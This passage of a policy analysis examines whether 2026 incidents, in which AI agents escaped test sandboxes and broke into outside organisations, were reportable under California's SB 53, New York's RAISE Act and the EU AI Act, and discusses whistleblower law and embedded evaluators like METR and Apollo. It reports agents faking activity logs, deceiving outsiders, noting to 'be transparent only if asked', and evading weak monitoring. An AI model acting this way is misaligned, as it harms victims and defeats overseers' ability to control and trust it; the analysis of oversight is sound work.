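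This is about a thirtieth of California's threshold, yet the model competed with some of the best American ones. DeepSeek's later models may be larger, but a developer that trains efficiently can build a capable model without having to report anything.

Concessions to opponents narrowed SB 53 in its last weeks in the legislature. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry groups opposed it or wanted further changes.

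### New York's shorter deadline

SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not cover any of the 2026 break-ins.

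The main difference is the deadline, which Hochul described as 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred. That is much shorter than 15 days, but a developer might take weeks to determine whether an event qualifies. The SEC's cybersecurity rule has the same weakness.

Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish an annual report. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act exempts universities doing academic research.

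The original version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had a wider definition. It covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would have been much more likely to meet that definition.

### Europe's two duties

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold.

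An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary code of practice gives more precise deadlines. Developers that sign it have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Ownership doesn't explain the split, since Google's parent and Meta are both listed companies controlled by their founders.

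Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $400 billion, the maximum is $12 billion, which is 12,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The second duty will apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. They will have to report any serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. EU lawmakers have postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Each country can decide whether to fine its own public authorities, so a government laboratory might not face fines.

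| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| What triggers a report | Mostly injury or catastrophe; some deception of the developer | Close to California's | Death or serious harm, infrastructure failure, breach of fundamental rights | Same as for models |
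| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives it | State emergency office | State financial regulator | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities |
| What the public must get | Nothing directly; anonymous totals go to lawmakers each year | An annual report | No incident reports | No incident reports |
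| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by national law within EU limits |
| Lighter treatment | No fine if revenue is $500 million or less | University research | None based on ownership | Some public authorities |

### Were the 2026 break-ins reportable in California?

Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that nearly every incident they studied appears to fall outside SB 53, though they leave a firm answer to lawyers. The text of SB 53 mostly supports them, but OpenAI's case is closer to the reporting threshold than Snow suggested.

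Three of the four kinds of incident are easy to rule out. Nobody is known to have died or been injured because of stolen weights. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury", which no known break-in has done. The damage from the Hugging Face attack fell far short of the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, although it was an autonomous cyberattack of the kind the act lists under that heading, and the act's definition of property is broad enough to include data.

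The fourth kind, deception of the developer, does not require anyone to be hurt. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, agents had tried out ways to fake records of their tool use in about 7% of the transcripts that the nonprofit METR examined.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the act's wording is narrower. It excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not to make the agents deceive OpenAI.

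The answer therefore depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a court could plausibly decide either way. About 700 agents took part in an attack that gave some of them administrator-level access to another company's systems, which is reasonable evidence that a much more damaging attack had become more likely. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get answers to a test, and that there was little monitoring to deceive because no monitor was reading their reasoning.

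The UK institute's tests fall outside the act because of a different phrase. One agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This was plainly deceptive, but the act covers only deception "against the frontier developer", and the agent deceived an outsider.

OpenAI's models had also left themselves instructions to conceal mistakes during training, including one to "be transparent only if asked". The exclusion for tests would not apply, but the behaviour showed no obvious risk of a catastrophe.

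| Incident | Reportable under SB 53? | What decides it | Reportable under the EU rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face | Officials said no, but it is arguable | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | Possibly |
| Claude enters outside organisations | No | No injury, and no known deception of Anthropic | Possibly, if it reached personal data |
| Agents in the UK institute's tests trick outsiders | No | "Against the frontier developer" | Doubtful |
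| A Meta model enters another company | No, on the known facts | No known injury or deception of Meta | Unclear, since Meta gave few details |
| Gemini enters three companies | No, on the known facts | No known injury or deception of Google | Probably not |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | No | No injury; Haiku 4.5 may be too small a model | Probably not |

Removing the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control category could have made a large difference. OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. If that had counted as discovering a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 10 June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Under the same change, Google's deadline would have fallen between 11 and 15 August, about five weeks before it spoke publicly.

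Even so, OpenAI might have missed that deadline, because the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what staff had found. SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. A wider definition would also need an internal reporting rule, or a company could be excused for not reporting an incident because of its own confusion.

As of early December, California had not published the number of reports it had received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act. The state's first annual summary is due in January 2027. A total of zero would not prove that companies broke the law, since they could have had dozens of break-ins, none of which met the definition.

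### The same incidents under European law

The European definition does not require 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it can cover smaller incidents. Claude's access to several hundred rows of real data could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights if it exposed personal information in violation of EU privacy law. Gemini's three break-ins are harder to fit under the definition because Gemini reportedly took no information and caused no damage.

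A developer might also argue that the act does not apply to tests of an unreleased model. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". Lawmakers probably didn't mean that phrase to cover an accidental connection to the internet. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, an internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, while agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol separately copied private test data into a public dataset. Whether the act covers an accident could therefore depend on which model caused it.

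The code of practice gives developers a stronger reason to report, because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. If the Hugging Face attack qualified, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. Meta did not sign the code, so it had no five-day deadline, but the act's general duty still applied. The Commission could not have fined any of the developers in July, when most learned of their incidents, because its power to impose fines began only in August.

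### Attempts to widen the duty

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the OpenAI incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would also have led to mandatory audits. The bill covered only incidents with evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so Wiener is probably right about the Hugging Face attack, but the milder break-ins might not have qualified.

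OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that include wider incident reporting, independent testing and state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

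Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) summarises AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December. The bill would require developers to report incidents like the summer's loss-of-control cases to the state within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. Anthropic told the public about its break-ins six days after finding them. Under the bill, it would have had to tell the state within 24 hours.

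AB 1 would also set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development, instead of $500 million in revenue. Low revenue would then be less likely to exempt a well-funded start-up or state-backed laboratory from the strictest duties.

Congress could override these state laws. SB 53 lets developers comply by following a federal reporting rule instead, if the state has approved that rule as at least as strict. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Donald Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

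In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day. It deals mainly with testing, so it would not replace a duty to report accidents. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it when the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

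Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states can exceed. A single federal rule would be simpler for developers. But if it copied SB 53's definition and barred states from going further, states could not broaden the wording that excluded most of the 2026 incidents.

### What happened when regulators ordered crash reports

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order covers crashes that meet certain conditions, such as a death, a trip to the hospital or an inflated airbag, if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and have had five since June 2025. They report less serious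 crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly.

A company only has to establish what happened in the crash, not whether investors would care, whether its software was to blame or whether the crash made a catastrophe more likely. The duty is the same regardless of ownership. The order has applied to Tesla, which is publicly listed; Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet; Cruise, which General Motors controlled; and privately held companies such as Nuro.

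Companies still differed in how much they disclosed under NHTSA's crash reporting rule. NHTSA publishes the reports under each company's name, but companies can ask it to withhold three things as confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. For years Tesla routinely withheld the written accounts, while Waymo generally let the public read them and published additional crash data of its own. In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had filed some reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

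Waymo has also kept information secret, and in 2022 it sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to stop the release of details such as how its cars handle emergencies. Tesla and Waymo's parent, Alphabet, are both publicly traded, so that cannot explain why Tesla and Waymo differ in how much they have published about their crashes.

The crash counts also have the same problem as counts of AI incidents. In roughly the first ten months of reporting, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them from Tesla. Tesla had a very large fleet, and many of its cars sent crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer whose cars sent no such data might never hear about a similar crash.

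On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging.

A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff tried to show officials a video, but a poor internet connection apparently interrupted it, and nobody told the officials what they had missed. California's motor vehicle department learned about the dragging from another government agency.

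| Consequence for Cruise | Amount |
|---|---|
| NHTSA penalty for incomplete reports | $1.5 million |
| Criminal fine, after Cruise admitted giving a false report | $500,000 |
| California utilities regulator's penalty | $112,500 |
| Loss of its California driverless permits | No fixed amount |

The three fines came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise. The lost permits did far more damage, because Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. California's $1 million fine for AI developers looks weak compared with the loss of a permit. If regulators could suspend testing, even the largest company would have a reason to report fully, but it would also have more to lose by admitting a serious incident.

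Crash reporting is an encouraging precedent, but crashes are unusually hard to hide. If a company doesn't report a crash, a damaged car, an injured person, the police or an insurer can still reveal it. When a model enters another organisation's network, the only complete record may be the developer's own logs.

### Whether the public should see the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) explains that state lawmakers and the governor will receive the reports, possibly with parts removed, but the act allows officials to share them without requiring it. The legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. This is a good argument for hiding a security flaw that hasn't been fixed, but a much weaker one once the victim has fixed it.

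*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) offers a stronger argument for confidentiality, based on reporting in nine industries. Systems meant to help an industry learn from its mistakes often need the opposite design from systems meant to punish those mistakes. Pilots can report errors to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can protect the pilots' identities. If the reports went straight to an agency that fines airlines, pilots would have more reason to keep quiet.

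Wei and Heim conclude that serving both purposes may require two systems. California has partly combined them. The Office of Emergency Services, which is not an AI regulator, handles the reports, but the attorney general, who can sue developers, may handle them too. A developer therefore has little reason to volunteer a borderline incident.

The aviation example supports confidential near-miss reports from individuals, but it does not justify hiding the basic facts when a company's model has broken into someone else's system. KQED points out that California already requires companies to tell people about data breaches, but no similar duty to inform the public covered the AI break-ins. Confidentiality also works badly where a state-owned developer would be reporting to its owner.

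A reasonable compromise is to publish the developer's name, the dates of the incident and its discovery, the type of system affected, and whether the victim knows. The technical account could remain confidential for a fixed period while victims make repairs. Anonymous annual totals would not let outsiders compare developers or check whether one had reported a known incident. Confidentiality needs an end date because, as the Tesla reports show, other companies learn very little from a list of crashes without an explanation of each one.

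### Whether a broad rule would produce too many reports

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. It is fair to worry about the number of reports. The UK institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. At that rate, a developer that reviewed 141,006 runs, as Anthropic did in July, would have about 11,600 to report. The true number would probably be much lower, because the institute had deliberately given its models internet access, but a small state office could still struggle to read all the reports.

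A narrower trigger would remove most of this noise. A rule covering only unauthorised entry into outside systems would have required Anthropic to file three reports in July, or one combined report, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

Regulators can also set different deadlines for different incidents, as NHTSA does for crashes. Developers could report break-ins within 24 hours and send a monthly table of failed attempts. The table should include the number of test runs reviewed, so that a developer doesn't look more dangerous just because it searched more thoroughly. NHTSA has adjusted its requirements several times since 2021, and an AI regulator would probably have to do the same as models misbehaved in new ways.

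## Staff reports, outside evaluators and independent detection

A developer can safely ignore a reporting rule if the only evidence of an incident is in logs that nobody else reads. The people most likely to reveal an unreported incident are the developer's staff, evaluators working inside the company, and outsiders who notice what its models did. Ownership affects how much each group can find out and what it risks by speaking up.

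### How often employees expose wrongdoing

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, journalists for 13%, regulators outside the financial markets for 13%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can claim a share of the money it recovers, and health care companies bill the government often. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

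The companies were all publicly traded, so the study can't show whether staff at private companies speak up less. It also covers only frauds that somebody exposed. The same three economists later estimated that about two thirds of frauds at large listed companies stay hidden. They based this estimate on former clients of Arthur Andersen, because those companies came under unusually close scrutiny after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002.

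### What securities law protects

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies and their contractors from punishing staff who report fraud or breaches of SEC rules, even if they only tell a manager. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for people who report to the SEC, worth 10% to 30% of the money collected in a case with penalties above $1 million. If the SEC collected $50 million from a developer for lying to investors about a break-in, an engineer who reported the lie to the SEC could receive $5 million to $15 million.

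Both laws apply only when an employee suspects a financial offence. An engineer at Alphabet who thinks managers are hiding a model's break-in would need to reasonably believe that the secrecy broke securities law, and a break-in is rarely material to a company that large. An engineer at a small listed developer would have a stronger case, because the incident could threaten the business.

Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections generally don't cover OpenAI's staff while the company is private. Dodd-Frank also applies to private companies, since they too can defraud investors. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate the company's staff agreements, alleging that employees needed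 permission before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

Listing may also make it easier for staff to leave and talk about incidents. Employees of a private developer often need its permission to sell their shares, which gives managers leverage over them. After a listing, they can usually sell on the open market within about six months. Until they sell, though, exposing an incident could reduce the value of their shares.

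### Laws written with AI staff in mind

SB 53 protects employees of both private and listed developers, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The report must concern a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A sales engineer who learned of a break-in would not be protected, nor would a safety researcher worried about something like Claude's false police tip. California's general employment law protects a wider group, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law.

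The act also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and share the reports with senior officers and directors every quarter.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and shareholders as well as employees. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act within three to six months, or immediately if the public is in imminent danger. The option of going to the press matters most at state-owned developers, where an employee who reports to the authorities may be reporting to the owner. The directive clearly helps staff at Mistral, but it is less clear whether it would help an engineer in San Francisco. It does not offer whistleblowers a reward.

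Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a security weakness, a breach of federal law or a developer's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. A developer that punished them could be required to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

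| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Covers private developers? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud, breaches of SEC rules | Mostly no | None |
| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | Possible securities violations | Yes | 10–30% of money collected |
| SB 53 | Staff who manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of the act | Yes | None |
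| EU directive | Staff, contractors, former staff and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Staff and contractors | Security weaknesses, legal breaches, serious dangers | Yes | None |

Legal protection for staff who report incidents can change a developer's behaviour even if nobody uses it. Suppose 20 people know about a hidden incident and each independently has a 2% chance of talking, which makes the chance of a leak about 33%. If protection raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance of a leak would be about 64%. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to wait, disclosure became the better choice for the developer once the chance of a leak passed 40%.

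### METR inside Anthropic

Staff can report only what they see, so two developers have also begun letting in outside evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's September 2026 promise that evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside Anthropic and, among other things, "report incidents". Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

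Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company chose METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The company wants to be accountable for its safety decisions but considers some of the evidence too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. METR can examine that evidence and publish its conclusions.

Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its risk team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They don't get customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, details of the models' design. METR can publish its analysis of both incidents and risks, and Anthropic can't veto it. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports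 that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may tell the public how much access it actually had.

A review that METR published on 20 October shows why inside access matters. The review predated the new terms, and Anthropic could have blocked it but did not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models had been low in July, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because the safeguards worked. 春夏冬 reports that METR had also seen unpublished examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitors responded. These led METR to believe that the monitoring was weaker than an outsider would have assumed from Anthropic's public reports.

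The next report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. That is plausible for a report on how quickly AI is speeding up research, but it would be a poor reason to hide the date of a break-in or whether the victim knew, since neither would help a rival train a better model.

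### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). The terms, set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, allow the company to ask for redactions and a delay before publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Time or scope | Main limits on publishing |
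|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Six people for four months | Redactions; staff remarks need confirmation |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | At first, one large training run | Redactions |
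| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Continues as the collaboration develops | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

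The restriction on Transluce is more serious. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so the public would not see Transluce's results on a model like that. The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which gives the nonprofit a source of information that doesn't pass through the company's managers.

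Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

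These limits matter because OpenAI's staff noticed agents misbehaving weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but its leaders failed to grasp the significance. An evaluator who could read staff messages might have spotted the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught it, because it arose much earlier in development.

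### Finding a few incidents among many records

Even an evaluator with full access can miss rare incidents. Anthropic's first three break-ins involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. If an evaluator had checked 10,000 of those runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

1 − (1 − 10,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶ ≈ 36%

A 90% chance would have required about 45,000 runs. Evaluators can do better by using software to search every record for signs of trouble, if the developer kept the records and the models did not alter them.

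Outside evaluators can also test a company's monitoring. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Such a test helps outsiders judge how many incidents the company is likely to have missed, though it may not uncover any of them.

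### Who can end the arrangements

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The first objection is stronger, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its evaluators. METR has published criticism of Anthropic despite the social ties, but a developer facing a very damaging report would have more reason to end the relationship.

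Payment is another weak point. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for similar work, although it would prefer a pooled fund or government money. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and the Chinese and state-owned developers do not appear to have announced anything comparable by early December. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a short pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so listed companies can accept this kind of scrutiny. The pilot ended on 16 March, before any of the break-ins with known dates.

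Anthropic agreed its terms while it was private. Now that it is listed, a critical METR report could move the share price, which gives its lawyers a new reason to press for redactions. Anthropic's requirement that evaluators hold no shares in the company removes one conflict of interest.

### Victims and incident databases

Victims can disclose an incident without the developer's permission, but only if they notice the intrusion. Hugging Face noticed its intrusion, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed theirs. Even a victim that finds an intruder may not know whose model it was. Transluce could link only some of the agent activity it found in public logs to a developer.

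Developers could publish the network addresses their agents use, as search engines do for their web crawlers. Outsiders could then identify an agent that had strayed outside a test, but not one that had moved to someone else's server.

Public databases collect what victims, journalists and researchers have already revealed. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors attach published reports to each entry. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news articles. Both therefore cover famous developers best, whether publicly traded or private. An incident at a state-owned developer is less likely to appear if the same government controls the local press.

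### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Some regulators can demand documents from a company instead of waiting for a leak. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported in October that the FTC had later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

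The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices at both listed and private companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when the investigation began, and the FTC kept its authority over Anthropic after the company listed. The agency has less power over genuine nonprofits, but OpenAI's business is a for-profit company. A developer owned by a foreign government would be harder to compel, especially if it had no staff or records in the United States.

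The public may still learn little, because the FTC normally keeps documents it obtains this way confidential unless it brings a case. The FTC's focus on deception could also discourage openness, because a developer that publishes detailed safety promises gives the agency more statements to test. The agency's power to act against unfair practices partly offsets this, since it doesn't depend on what the company claimed.

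### Could the aviation model work?

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 as a way to spread such warnings. NASA runs it, and pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report to it confidentially. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence for an unintentional violation, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. It warns against using them to measure how often problems occur, since people choose whether to report.

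AI developers would find aviation's confidential reporting system harder to copy. Once a pilot's name is removed, thousands of people could have written the report. Only a handful of companies run advanced hacking tests, so a report detailed enough to be useful might identify the developer and even the team. AI engineers also have no licence for a regulator to protect. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or being sued by their employer, and a regulator's promise not to fine them would not prevent either.

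Rivalry also discourages developers from sharing incident reports, because a description of how a model escaped could reveal how capable it is. American nuclear operators have shared safety lessons through their own institute since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, even though there are few of them. But many did not compete for customers because they were local monopolies, and they all knew that another accident could shut down the whole industry.

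In July, this rivalry did not stop Irregular from warning the developers it worked for, because none of them had to admit anything to a competitor. But the warning did not prompt Google to tell the public.
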